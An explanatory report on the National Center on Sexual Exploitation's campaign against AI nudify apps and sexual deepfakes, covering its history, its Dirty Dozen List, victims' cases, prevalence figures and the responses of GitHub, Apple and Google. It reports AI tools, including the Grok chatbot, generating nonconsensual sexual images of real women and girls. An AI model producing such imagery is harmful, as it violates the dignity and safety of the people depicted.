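# The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's campaign against nudify apps and AI deepfake imagery

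## What nudify apps are, who NCOSE is and how its campaign works

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) is an anti-pornography group in Washington, DC. Since 2023 it has campaigned against nudify apps (also called undress apps), which use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. NCOSE counts these images as image-based sexual abuse (IBSA), its umbrella term for sexual violation through real or forged images of a person.

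NCOSE directs most of its pressure at intermediaries rather than at developers or users. These are the companies that host, list, advertise or take payment for nudify apps and the images they make, or help people find them. Its main instrument is the Dirty Dozen List, published annually, of twelve entities that it calls mainstream contributors to sexual exploitation. The group has campaigned against pornography since 1962, under three names, and its AI campaign is a recent addition to that work.

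### What a nudify app does

A user uploads a photo to a nudify app. An image model replaces the clothed part of the picture with a naked body that matches the pose and lighting, and leaves the face unchanged. The photo doesn't show what the clothes cover, so the model generates whatever its training images make likely. This is little comfort to the person in the picture, because the face is real and a stranger can't easily tell that the body is fake.

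The research firm Graphika tracked nudify services from August 2025 to March 2026. Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* describes sites that sell videos as well as still pictures, including fake videos of the person performing sexual acts. The people shown are mostly women and girls.

Face-swapping, an older method, puts someone's face on a performer in existing pornography, while a nudify app needs only a photo of the person. Both methods produce sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered sexual images or videos of real people, made without their consent. Face-swapping software is a dual-use tool because it also has lawful uses, such as in film, but it is hard to say the same of an app that exists to undress people. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery, wrote that "there is no positive use case for these tools" in *CSA partners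 from around the world join forces* (2026), a joint call with other child protection groups for a universal ban.

A general image generator draws or edits whatever the user describes, and the limits its maker sets determine whether it will undress a real person. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is not a nudify app, but for some weeks people could use it as one. In January NCOSE (2026) condemned a new Grok feature on Musk's social network X that let users undress pictures of real women. The detection company Copyleaks estimated that Grok was at one point producing about one nonconsensual sexual image a minute. NCOSE's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* cites this estimate from the Washington Post. In April NCOSE (2026) cited an NBC News investigation that had found dozens more sexual images and videos of real people on X from the previous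 month, many of them showing actors and pop stars in skimpier clothes than they had worn.

### The companies a nudify app depends on

NCOSE's 2024 web page about GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, includes *An Ecosystem of Exploitation*, a story about a fictional woman that combines the experiences of several survivors. She finds fake nudes of herself online and at first blames a few "anomalous creeps." She then learns that the code for the tool that made them came from GitHub, that Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Discord, Telegram and LinkedIn carried ads or profiles for the tool, that its website used services from Cloudflare, and that Apple's store distributed the apps through which all this reached her. The story is not evidence about any one case, but it gives a fair picture of how NCOSE sees the problem.

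The code host comes first, storing a program's source code and letting other developers copy and change it. It can delete a project and the copies on its own site, and refuse new uploads, but it cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. NCOSE claims that the "vast majority" of deepfakes, nudify apps and AI-made child abuse imagery originate on GitHub, but the page gives no count of nudify apps to support that.

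A web host keeps the service's site online, and related companies carry its traffic. If either drops the service, the site goes offline until the operator finds a replacement, which may not take long. Patane found operators running several web addresses for the same service, so losing one has little effect on them.

App stores can withdraw more services from nudify apps than most companies can. They review each app before anyone can download it, and they can stop listing it, showing it in search results or selling it advertising. NCOSE's *Failing The Kids It Claims To Protect* (2026) cites the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that identified 47 apps in Apple's store in January 2026 that could undress women in photos or put them in a bikini. Apple's store rated some of them suitable for nine-year-olds. NCOSE also cites a survey in which 70% of the young people who had made AI pornography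 of someone else said they got the app from their device's app store. It does not say how many people that percentage is based on, and the number may be small, because few respondents in such surveys admit to having done it.

Search engines can remove a service from their results or rank it lower. The people who promote these services try to counter this. Many are affiliates, outsiders who earn a commission on each customer they bring in. Patane found that some had planted promotional documents on dozens of university and government websites, which search engines tend to rank highly.

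Advertising platforms can reject ads for nudify services and close the accounts behind them. Patane identified four separate networks of Facebook pages that ran such ads. Patane also identified a network of about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated, that promoted a single service in more than 74,000 posts between April 2025 and February 2026.

Payment processors are the last pressure point. Many services sell credits that customers spend on images, and processors can refuse to handle these sales, though services can still take cryptocurrency. It is unclear how much money is involved. One service claims that its affiliates have earned $2.6 million, which Patane could not verify. NCOSE has used this tactic before. In 2020 it led a coalition that urged card companies to stop serving the pornography site Pornhub. Visa and Mastercard did so that December, after Nicholas Kristof wrote a New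 York Times column about the site.

None of these companies can end the trade alone. *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, a study by the British research group Centre for Information Resilience, calls bots on the messaging app "storefronts" because the audience, the money and the computers that generate the images are often elsewhere, so a new bot can replace a deleted one. NCOSE's preference for these targets still makes sense, because Microsoft and Apple, unlike an anonymous developer, have public reputations to protect. Both also already had rules against sexually exploitative material that NCOSE could accuse them of failing to enforce.

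### From Operation Yorkville to NCOSE

Three New York clergymen of different faiths started the group in 1962 as Operation Yorkville, out of concern about pornography and "salacious" magazines. Morton Hill, a Catholic priest, was its public face. In 1963 it began trying to ban *Fanny Hill*, an eighteenth-century erotic novel, but the effort failed at the Supreme Court in 1966. The group became Morality in Media in 1968. Hill sat on a presidential commission on obscenity and dissented when its 1970 report recommended repealing the obscenity laws that applied to adults. The Supreme Court cited his dissent in 1973 when it upheld such laws.

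Morality in Media attacked federal arts grants, sex shops, safer-sex information and same-sex marriage as well as pornography. In 2009, after a mass shooting in Binghamton, New York, it published a statement linking gay marriage to mass murder. By then prosecutors and politicians had lost interest in obscenity cases, and the group's president, Bob Peters, conceded that "the war is over and we have lost."

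NCOSE took its present name in 2015, when its president was Patrick Trueman, who had run the Justice Department's obscenity section under George H. W. Bush. It also began to speak of exploitation and public health instead of morality and decency. NCOSE drafted much of a Utah resolution that declared pornography a public health hazard, and fifteen other states passed versions of it. No global health agency supports the claim. The group also opposes the decriminalization of sex work. In December 2023 its chief executive, Dawn Hawkins, apologized for past harm to LGBTQ people.

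Morality in Media supported the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which restricted indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down those restrictions the next year, but Section 230, the part of the act that shields online services from most liability for what others post, survived. This history bears directly on the AI campaign because NCOSE now wants Congress to repeal Section 230.

Hawkins no longer leads the group. Marcel van der Watt is president and chief executive as of spring 2026, according to the conservative Christian outlet Daily Citizen (*Zuckerberg, Grok, Messaging Platforms Dominate 2026 Dirty Dozen List*, 2026). Haley McNamara, the executive director and chief strategy officer, speaks for NCOSE in most of its statements on AI, and Dani Pinter is its chief legal officer. NCOSE is a tax-exempt charity and asks for donations on its campaign pages.

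NCOSE describes itself as "non-partisan." The word is unremarkable in the narrow sense that US tax law bars charities of its kind from backing candidates, but it is less convincing as a description of NCOSE's outlook. The board members on its letterhead in April 2023 included a retired Catholic bishop, the head of the Catholic Daughters of the Americas and Alan Sears, former president of the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom. They also included Swanee Hunt, an ambassador under Bill Clinton, and Donna Hughes, a University of Rhode Island professor. Opposition to prostitution and pornography has long drawn some feminists and liberals as well as religious conservatives, and NCOSE recruits from both groups, though its own roots are plainly in religious conservatism.

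### How the Dirty Dozen List works

NCOSE has published the list since 2013. Haley Halverson, an NCOSE vice president, told The Christian Post that its purpose was to "name and shame" mainstream companies.

NCOSE staff start by searching a platform, taking screenshots and adding findings from journalists and other groups. For the second GitHub listing, they searched the site for one early nudify tool and got 54 results in May 2023 and 68 in February 2024. NCOSE's *GitHub on 2024 Dirty Dozen List* (2024), the letter that told the company of its listing, gives the increase as 20%, but it is 26%. More seriously, the letter counts every search result as a nudify project, which a search for a tool's name can't prove. The staff had also reported projects through GitHub's own form in November 2023 and, by NCOSE's account, received only automated replies.

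NCOSE then sends a notification letter to the company's chief executive. The first letter to GitHub is dated April 28, 2023, and NCOSE planned to reveal that year's list on May 2. The second, also addressed to Microsoft's chief executive, is dated April 3, 2024, a week before that year's reveal. Neither letter gave GitHub a realistic chance to make changes before the reveal.

Both letters make essentially the same five requests of GitHub: ban projects for sexual deepfakes, nudifying and AI-generated pornography; ban tools that collect pornography and explicit images in bulk; moderate the site proactively; make school students' projects private by default; and add parental controls and age limits. The first two requests cover pornography in general, whether or not it depicts a real person who has not consented.

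NCOSE then reveals the list at an online event, accompanied by press releases and a page for each target with the evidence and requests. It asks supporters to press the companies themselves, usually through mass emails to executives. It is hard to tell how many do so. In *Mainstream Contributors To Sexual Exploitation* (2026), the page that advertised the 2026 reveal, NCOSE said it had mobilized "tens of thousands" of people over the life of the list, but in *The 2026 Dirty Dozen List* (2026), the page that replaced it, NCOSE said only "thousands".

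When a company on the list changes something, NCOSE announces a victory and usually shares the credit with its supporters. "Thanks to you, Apple removed 4 nudifying apps!" it told them in 2024. NCOSE claims more than 100 policy victories since 2010 across all its campaigns. In counting them, it assumes that its pressure caused the changes.

### The AI entries, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, GitHub became the first company NCOSE put on the list mainly for AI sexual imagery, and it stayed there in 2024. Apple was also on the 2024 list, for complaints that included nudify apps, weak parental controls, and child sexual abuse material (CSAM, sexually explicit imagery of anyone under 18) on its iCloud storage service. NCOSE's 2024 page about GitHub also referred readers to NCOSE's pages about Discord and Reddit for examples of sexual deepfakes.

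In 2025 NCOSE made Section 230 the sole target of its Dirty Dozen List, naming no companies, and filled the twelve places with people whose lawsuits against platforms had been hindered by that law. *The 2025 Dirty Dozen List is Here* (2025) explained that NCOSE was tired of playing "whack-a-mole" with one corporation after another and that it was time to "stop accepting incremental change." AI imagery nearly disappeared from the list. The twelve cases in *2025 Dirty Dozen List Reveals 12 Survivors Prevented from Justice* (2025) concern grooming, trafficking and real images of abuse, and none involves AI imagery.

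The Dirty Dozen List released on March 31, 2026, again named companies and again included AI. Our Rescue's *The 2026 Dirty Dozen List* (2026), a summary by an anti-trafficking charity that had no part in the list, reproduces NCOSE's reasons for each of the twelve entries. NCOSE listed Grok for generating sexual imagery and X for many reasons, including deepfake pornography. The Apple App Store also returned, with nudify apps now part of a broader complaint about misleading age ratings. On April 17, NCOSE urged Apple and Google to remove ads for nudify apps and the ability to search for them (*New Research Finds Apple App Store and Google Play Target Users*, 2026).

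NCOSE normally ends its page on a target with requests for improvement. But in *Where Privacy Shields Predators* (2026), which cites research on Telegram bots that undress people in photos, NCOSE says it has no confidence in Telegram and that the company "should be shut down" unless it is completely overhauled.

GitHub is not on the 2026 list, and no company is on it for web hosting or payment processing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, became the first individual NCOSE has listed. Its summary of the case against him covers grooming, sextortion, trafficking and chatbots, but not the nudify ads that Patane was finding on Facebook that same month.

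## NCOSE's case: image-based sexual abuse, corporate enablers and harm to students

NCOSE's senior legal counsel, Christen Price (2025), submitted written testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 21, 2025, two days after President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. She argued that companies that profit from sexual deepfakes share the blame for them and will stop only when the deepfakes cost them money.

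### Price's argument

A sexual deepfake puts a woman into pornography without her consent, which in Price's view violates her dignity and her control over her own body, even though nobody has touched her. A face-swap also harms the woman whose body appears in the original footage. Being careful online offers little protection. Molly Kelley, a Minnesota woman, had always kept her social media private, but a close family friend made deepfakes of her and 84 other women.

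The harm is also hard to end. A victim would have to get every copy off the internet and the hard drive of everyone who had downloaded one, so Price calls this a form of exploitation that is "impossible to fully exit." If nobody can undo the harm, removing images and punishing their makers both come too late, and the law has to deter people from making them at all. Much of NCOSE's case depends on this argument. It explains why the group wants more than the Take It Down Act, which gives a platform 48 hours to remove an image that people can copy in seconds.

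Price argues that individuals commit the crimes, but that abuse on this scale also has enablers, established businesses that make money from it. NCOSE aims to "make it costly for them instead, so that they stop." One example in her footnotes is Mr. Deepfakes, the best-known site for these videos, which had 13 million visitors a month in 2023 and closed in May 2025. Price links the closure to the Take It Down Act, but CBS News, her source, reported in its headline that a service provider had pulled its support. If that was the cause, one supplier's decision closed the site, which is consistent with NCOSE's focus on enablers.

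Deepfake pornography is arguably also an equality problem, because any man can make it of any woman with a photo online, and some women will leave jobs or public life as a result. Bree Smith, a television meteorologist in Nashville, gave up her job after months of fighting deepfakes that scammers were using to sell sexual encounters. The owner of Mr. Deepfakes said that consent wasn't really required because "it's a fantasy, it's not real." This reply is weak if the harm lies in the humiliation and harassment that follow, since neither depends on anyone believing the picture.

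Price spends her opening pages on ordinary pornography, which she describes as "propaganda for sexual assault." Someone who sees nothing wrong with adult pornography could still accept every step of the argument about deepfakes. But NCOSE treats pornography and deepfakes as one problem, and its definitions reflect that.

### What NCOSE counts as IBSA

NCOSE explains its terms in *Identifying Image-based Sexual Abuse* (Thompson, McNamara and colleagues, 2024). The guide's definition of image-based sexual abuse covers the "abuse, exploitation, or weaponization of any image depicting the person." It includes sharing sexual pictures without consent, collecting and trading them, filming a rape, secret filming, sexual extortion, pressuring someone to make sexual images, and assaulting a person's avatar in virtual reality.

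The same list includes AI-generated IBSA, which NCOSE divides into two kinds. "Forged pornography" shows a real, identifiable person and includes both face-swaps and the output of nudify apps. "New" pornography usually shows someone who doesn't exist. NCOSE counts this as abuse too, because the models were trained on pictures of real people who never agreed to that use, including in some cases pictures of rape or child abuse. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), an academic paper, similarly argues that developers can victimize children again by training models on images of their abuse. But NCOSE's argument makes nearly all AI pornography abusive by definition, whoever it shows, which is presumably why it asked GitHub to ban tools for AI-generated pornography altogether.

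The guide tells readers to stop using "nonconsensual intimate imagery," a common term in law and policy, because extortion and harassment are not intimate and many of the source photos show people fully dressed. It gives no such argument against "deepfake porn," but NCOSE's own usage favors "forged pornography" and "AI-generated IBSA," probably because "forged" and "abuse" both imply a wrong, while "deepfake" just names a technique. In The Hotline's *Guiding the Narrative*, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a group that campaigns against image abuse, objects that "deepfake" came from the perpetrators, through the Reddit account that distributed such images. It prefers "sexually explicit digital forgeries."

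NCOSE doesn't keep to its own vocabulary. Price says "deepfake pornography" throughout her testimony, and in January NCOSE (2026) accused X of letting users create "nonconsensual intimate images," a phrase NCOSE's guide rejects.

A more important inconsistency concerns children. Thompson and colleagues state that CSAM is "not to be confused with IBSA." By that rule, most of the student cases NCOSE cites are not IBSA because they involve minors, yet Price lists them as examples of it. The difference matters legally because federal law has long banned sexual images made by altering a photo of a real child, whereas adults had much less protection before 2025. The school cases are the most upsetting part of NCOSE's argument, but the largest gap in federal law was in its protection of adults.

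### The students

NCOSE's *Apple Removed Nudifying Apps* opens with 12-year-olds in Florida whose male classmates made sexual images from innocent photos of them and passed the images around. Price adds two more cases. At an Illinois high school, someone turned photos of at least 30 students into explicit images and shared them with classmates; three teachers were also victims. In Florida, a boy Brooke Currey had never met took a photo from her Instagram account, made a deepfake and circulated it on Snapchat. Two years later, she still hadn't been able to get every image removed and didn't know who had seen them.

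These cases are good evidence that the harm is real and can last, but weaker evidence against the companies, because NCOSE doesn't identify the tool used in any of them. It uses the case of the Florida 12-year-olds to introduce its campaign against Apple but doesn't say whether the boys got an app from Apple's store.

A recent case at Radnor High School in Pennsylvania comes closer to the evidence NCOSE needs. According to 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart*, a freshman spent $250 on a subscription to an app from Apple's App Store and allegedly used it to put five classmates' faces on nude bodies. He told his friends it was "worth every penny." If the account is right, he found and paid for the tool in a mainstream store, where Apple normally takes a commission on such sales.

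It is uncertain how typical this is. The 70% figure that NCOSE cites for app stores comes from *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. Only 24 respondents had made such images, so the 70% represents about 17 people.

In several cases the students were as angry at their school as at the boys. At Cascade High School in Iowa, 44 girls learned that classmates had made fake nudes of them. They said the school warned their families not to talk about it, offered no counseling and left them sitting next to the boys they held responsible, according to *The Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US hotline for child sexual exploitation. A Louisiana middle school expelled one victim for starting a fight with a boy she accused, according to an AP report (Hollingsworth, 2026). Radnor parents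 also say administrators failed their daughters.

These schools don't seem to be exceptions. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) draws on 52 interviews and the records of four school districts. It found that teachers generally have no training for such incidents and that schools may be slow to act on a tip, or more interested in discipline than in helping the victim, which makes the trauma worse. In November, *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reported new data showing that many educators still know little about the risk. Price asked the Senate for three more laws, none of them about schools. Cutting off the apps would prevent some cases but wouldn't help victims whose classmates already have the pictures.

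Most of the evidence on how badly victims suffer is their own testimony. Price reports anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts, and says that some victims have died by suicide. She relies heavily on a 2023 Harvard master's thesis by Victoria Rousay, who is also named as an author of NCOSE's guide. These accounts show that the harm can be severe, but not how often it is. NCOSE also cites a survey in which victims of IBSA had significantly worse mental health than other people, but the comparison covers IBSA in general, so it can't isolate the effect of a forged image.

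In the Thorn survey, 84% of young people said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. Of the 82 respondents who said someone had made such an image of them, 34% told a parent or another trusted adult in the family, while 62% of the other respondents expected that they would tell one if it happened to them. Schools and parents may therefore never hear of many cases.

### Who is suing

NCOSE's Law Center sues companies on behalf of victims, but there is no sign that it represents any student in a deepfake case. Its *Law Center* page, from about 2024, lists suits against Twitter, pornography sites, hotel chains and the state of Nevada. None of the suits concerns AI images. The closest to a student deepfake case involves a college field hockey team that a man secretly filmed in a locker room, but that footage was real. More recently, NCOSE's *Multiple Porn Sites Sued for Violating Kansas Age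 Verification Law* named X, Pornhub, XVideos and XHamster as the companies its clients were suing for sexual exploitation.

The case against X concerns real, not deepfake, abuse images of two boys, which NCOSE says X refused to remove. NCOSE described the case in the same January statement that condemned Grok. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 does not protect X from some of the boys' claims.

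Other lawyers have brought the suits over AI images. In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, a nudify app. She says a classmate used the app in 2023 on an Instagram photo of her at the beach. Her lawyers are Shane Vogt, a Florida trial lawyer, and John Langford of a Yale clinic, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. ClothOff says that using its service to make CSAM is "technically impossible."

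Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in California in March 2026, Yona reported for the legal site FindLaw. They allege that a perpetrator, since arrested, used an app that ran on xAI's technology to make sexual images of them, then traded the images online for sexual images of other children. Their lawyers, from Lieff Cabraser and Baehr-Jones Law, say one girl has recurring nightmares and another cannot sleep without medical help. Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that a fourth plaintiff had joined the suit, a Wyoming woman in her twenties whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexually explicit files.

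*Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* (Varona, 2026) reports that in June more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a Pennsylvania private school and several unnamed AI companies. They allege that the school did nothing while boys made hundreds of sexual images of at least 59 girls. The school appears to be Lancaster Country Day School. Nothing connects NCOSE to this suit either.

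NCOSE's absence from these cases doesn't weaken its argument, and the ClothOff case supports it. Vogt had already sued the classmate but could learn very little because people invoked their right against self-incrimination. ClothOff's company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the people the complaint names as its developers are in Belarus, so even serving them with the lawsuit is difficult. Criminal law is an uncertain alternative when the offender is a child. At Westfield High School in New Jersey, where boys made fake nudes of 14-year-old Francesca Mani and other girls, prosecutors charged nobody, according to New Jersey 101.5, while prosecutors in Iowa charged four boys. Pfefferkorn is skeptical of criminal charges for minors and prefers counseling or education. If victims can't reach the app's owners and the courts shouldn't punish the boys harshly, the companies in between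 are obvious targets for pressure.

### How common is it?

Price told the Senate that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99% of the people targeted in deepfake pornography are women. Both figures come from a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, a commercial security site, and they have changed as people repeated them. NCOSE's guide applies the 98% to "images" instead of videos. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools*, an academic paper, repeats a British report's claim that 98% of all deepfakes are sexual and 99% show girls or women. A 2023 count of online videos can't support a claim about all deepfakes. It provides almost no evidence about still pictures that teenagers send each other privately, and it was made before people could use a general chatbot such as Grok to undress someone in a picture.

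Surveys of young people are a better guide, though their results vary widely. In Thorn's survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. The rate was highest, at 10%, among younger teenage boys and young adult women. This doesn't fit the 99% figure, at least for teenagers. One possible explanation is sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release real or fake sexual images and often target boys for money. Girls still seem to be the usual victims when the culprit is a classmate, as in nearly all the school cases above.

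*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) gives a much higher estimate. In its survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17, 36.3% said that someone had made a sexualized AI image of them without their consent, and 33.2% said that someone had shared one. More than half had made at least one image with a nudify tool, a count that includes consensual use. The tools spread between the two surveys, and "sexualized" is a broader word than "nude," but these facts don't easily explain a sixfold difference. Steel calls the study exploratory, and its result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that a third of teenagers are victims.

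European figures fall between the two. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* cites a Spanish study in which one in five young people said someone had made AI nudes of them before they were 18. It also cites a British survey in which 13% of teenagers had "experienced" nude deepfakes, which may include seeing one of somebody else. Thorn's latest survey, *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), combines deepfake nudes with other sexual harms and gives no separate rate.

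Pfefferkorn concluded in mid-2025 that the problem's prevalence in schools was probably "not overwhelmingly high," because very few incidents were known in a country with 54 million schoolchildren. However, schools may handle many cases quietly, and her interviews ended in February 2025. NCOSE's preferred umbrella term, IBSA, also makes prevalence harder to measure. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the research, found few studies of how common deepfake abuse is, partly because researchers count it together with other kinds of IBSA.

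The hotline figures need the most care. A report counts as AI-related when a company ticks a box marked "Generative AI," and companies tick it for different reasons. Price cited a rise in these reports to NCMEC, from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, as evidence on deepfake pornography. In November 2025 NCMEC announced 440,000 for the first half of that year. Most of these were not reports of AI-generated abuse images, although Hollingsworth described them that way.

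Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explained the error in January 2026, after Bloomberg uncovered it. Amazon had filed about 380,000 of the half-year's reports (485,000 by another count), and none of them involved AI-generated material. Amazon had scanned data meant for training its models and reported anything that matched known abuse images. It deliberately set the matching loosely, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives," according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon's AI division had filed 30,759 reports in 2024, so Price's 67,000 may include many of the same type.

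The full-year total for 2025 was 1.5 million. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks it down as follows.

| What the AI-related reports of 2025 concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon reports with no usable information | 1.1 million |
| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools, without text prompts | over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to say what | over 133,000 |
| Users uploading an image and asking for CSAM in text | over 30,000 |
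| CSAM found in AI training data | over 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | about 3,000 |

Two other figures, both from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, are closer to what NCOSE is describing. NCMEC staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, and in 2024 and 2025 they knew of more than 275 children directly victimized by such images. The real number of children is probably far higher, since the Iowa and Pennsylvania schools alone account for 103 girls.

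## What the companies did, and whether NCOSE's pressure caused it

Since 2024, several companies that NCOSE has pressed over nudify apps have changed their rules or removed apps and ads, and NCOSE counts these changes among its victories. Its claim to credit is most plausible for GitHub, which proposed a new rule days after the 2024 Dirty Dozen List came out. At Apple, Google and Meta, changes usually came soon after a journalist or researcher had reported specific apps or ads to the company, and similar ones kept appearing.

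### GitHub

NCOSE wrote to GitHub on April 3, 2024, and released its list a week later. On April 18 GitHub proposed a rule, which it adopted in May. The rule, set out in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*, bars projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of synthetic media to make nonconsensual intimate images or disinformation.

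GitHub's proposal would partly meet one of NCOSE's five requests, a ban on projects for sexual deepfakes, nudifying and AI-generated pornography. GitHub's rule depends on consent, so it covers the first two but not tools for making pornography of people who don't exist. The proposal doesn't address the other four requests. GitHub added the ban on disinformation tools on its own initiative.

GitHub attributed the rule to rising concern about deepfake videos and robocalls in 2024, a major election year, and to several high-profile cases of sexual deepfakes that had led to proposed state and federal laws. It did not mention NCOSE. It modeled the rule on its malware policy, which bans actively harmful projects but allows dual-use code shared for security research.

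NCOSE thinks its campaign was the real reason. Its *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* points out that the proposal came only a week after the list and calls this "highly unlikely to be a coincidence." But a week is very little time for a large company to draft a rule, clear it with its lawyers and prepare a public consultation, so GitHub had probably started work before the list came out, and perhaps before the letter arrived. NCOSE had been complaining about GitHub since April 2023, and its pressure could still have helped get the company to consider the issue. The fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread across X in January 2024 could also have helped, and they got far more attention than any NCOSE letter.

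NCOSE says it repeatedly asked contacts at GitHub and Microsoft whether they had made any of the changes it wanted, and that none of them mentioned the new rule or even acknowledged the campaign. GitHub's silence doesn't show whether the campaign led to the rule. The company might have given in to NCOSE and kept quiet to avoid encouraging more campaigns, or it might have ignored NCOSE all along.

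NCOSE also says, unfairly, that GitHub made the change "quietly." GitHub announced the proposal on its blog and invited comments until May 20. NCOSE noticed the rule only in September, when the White House publicized voluntary commitments by AI developers, including GitHub. It seems to have missed the month-long comment period, when it could have argued publicly for its other requests.

Under the new rule, GitHub removed several projects, including DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program. NCOSE claims that DeepFaceLab's code created 95% of all deepfakes, but gives no source. The figure appears to come from the program's project page, where its developers advertised that more than 95% of deepfake videos were made with it. Even if that was once true of videos, it can't be true of all deepfakes, because nudify apps and general image generators don't need face-swapping software.

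It is unclear whether DeepFaceLab stayed off the site, and GitHub's earlier bans had not worked well. In 2019 GitHub promised to ban DeepNude, an early nudify tool, and similar projects. NCOSE's 2024 letter reported that the original code was still on the site and that users had copied projects based on it more than 4,000 times. In late 2022 GitHub also suspended a popular interface for the image generator Stable Diffusion because it linked to add-ons that helped people make sexual images of apparent minors. GitHub reinstated the project a few months later, after the links were removed, though NCOSE says people could still reach the add-ons through GitHub. NCOSE's victory announcement gives no new count to compare with the 68 nudify projects it had reported that February, so there is no good measure of the rule's effect.

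### The app stores

NCOSE's *A Tsunami of “Nudifying” Apps Advertised on Meta Platforms* credits Apple with removing four nudify apps "just weeks" after the 2024 list came out, and LinkedIn with removing promotions for nudify bots. The news site AppleInsider places Apple's removal no later than April 26, which fits that timing. But Apple had another reason to act. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, Apple's earlier removals of individual apps followed media investigations. The LinkedIn claim is harder to judge because NCOSE is its only source.

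Two years later, in January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found 47 similar apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's, including 38 that were in both. It tested each app by uploading AI-generated photos of women who don't exist and asking the app to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, examined whether the companies' app stores led people to such apps. About 40% of the apps in the top results for terms such as "undress" could generate images of a woman nude or nearly nude. Apple's first result for "deepfake" was an ad for an app that put a clothed woman's face on a topless woman in a video. Google advertised an app with a template called "AI remove clothes" and another that promised to generate "forced sex" from a portrait. The stores' search suggestions led to 11 more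 apps.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) describes a third test, which used accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy. Testers could download dozens of nudify apps even with parental controls on, because both stores base age ratings on what developers tell them about their apps. Apps that the stores later removed kept working on the test phones.

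| Test in 2026 | How the researchers searched | Apps that could undress people | What the stores then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Terms such as "nudify," plus a list from CNBC | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google | 27 or 28 at Apple, 31 at Google |
| April | Seven terms, top ten results | 18 of 46 at Apple, 20 of 49 at Google, before search suggestions | 15 at Apple, 7 at Google |
| October | Fourteen terms, top 15 results, a teenager's accounts | 135 across both stores | Some at both, number not given |

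The method changed each time, so these figures can't show whether the problem grew. The companies did, however, remove apps in response to the researchers' findings. In January Apple and Google both asked the researchers for their list and removed many of the apps on it within days. NCOSE gave a similar account of an earlier group of apps that had posed as ordinary photo editors, writing in its April statement that Apple removed them "after journalists exposed them."

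Exposure also changed some of the apps that stayed. When the researchers retested DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart, three apps from the January report, none still produced nudes, though all three would put a woman in a bikini. These improvements depended on somebody testing each app and telling the store about it.

A larger test suggests that many more apps have the same fault. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown manually tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores, and 109 (70%) could make sexual deepfakes. Another 16 refused some attempts but not others, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). Some developers had failed to add safeguards. Many others advertised on pornography sites and social media to people who wanted fake nudes, while keeping their app store descriptions tame.

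The apps in the January report had 705 million downloads and $117 million in lifetime revenue, and those in the October report had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion. These totals, from the analytics firm AppMagic, cover all uses of each app, not just nudifying. DreamFace, for instance, also makes talking avatars and lip-sync videos. The October search included ordinary terms such as "AI photo editor," which probably added much bigger apps, and that would explain most of the increase.

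In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026), a campaign director at the feminist group UltraViolet, writes that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from nudify apps. This misreads the figure, which is the apps' total revenue. The stores take up to 30% of that, or about $1.2 billion at most, and nobody knows how much of their share came from undressing people. By comparison, the ten highest-earning apps from the Cornell and Georgetown test that were still in Apple's store made a little over $186,000 in a month.

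Apple and Google both say they already prohibit nudify apps. Apple blames developers who add the feature after its reviewers have approved an app, a practice it calls "bait-and-switch." Google says it investigates reported violations, and that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets its store's age ratings. Neither company answered when the researchers asked in April what it does with the revenue from apps that break its rules.

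One later change matches what NCOSE asked of both companies in April. By October, both stores blocked searches for "nudify," "undress," "deepnude" and "deepfake," at least on the teenager's accounts, but still showed those accounts ads for nudify apps. NCOSE's April request repeated what the Tech Transparency Project had published two days earlier, so at best NCOSE shares the credit for the blocked searches.

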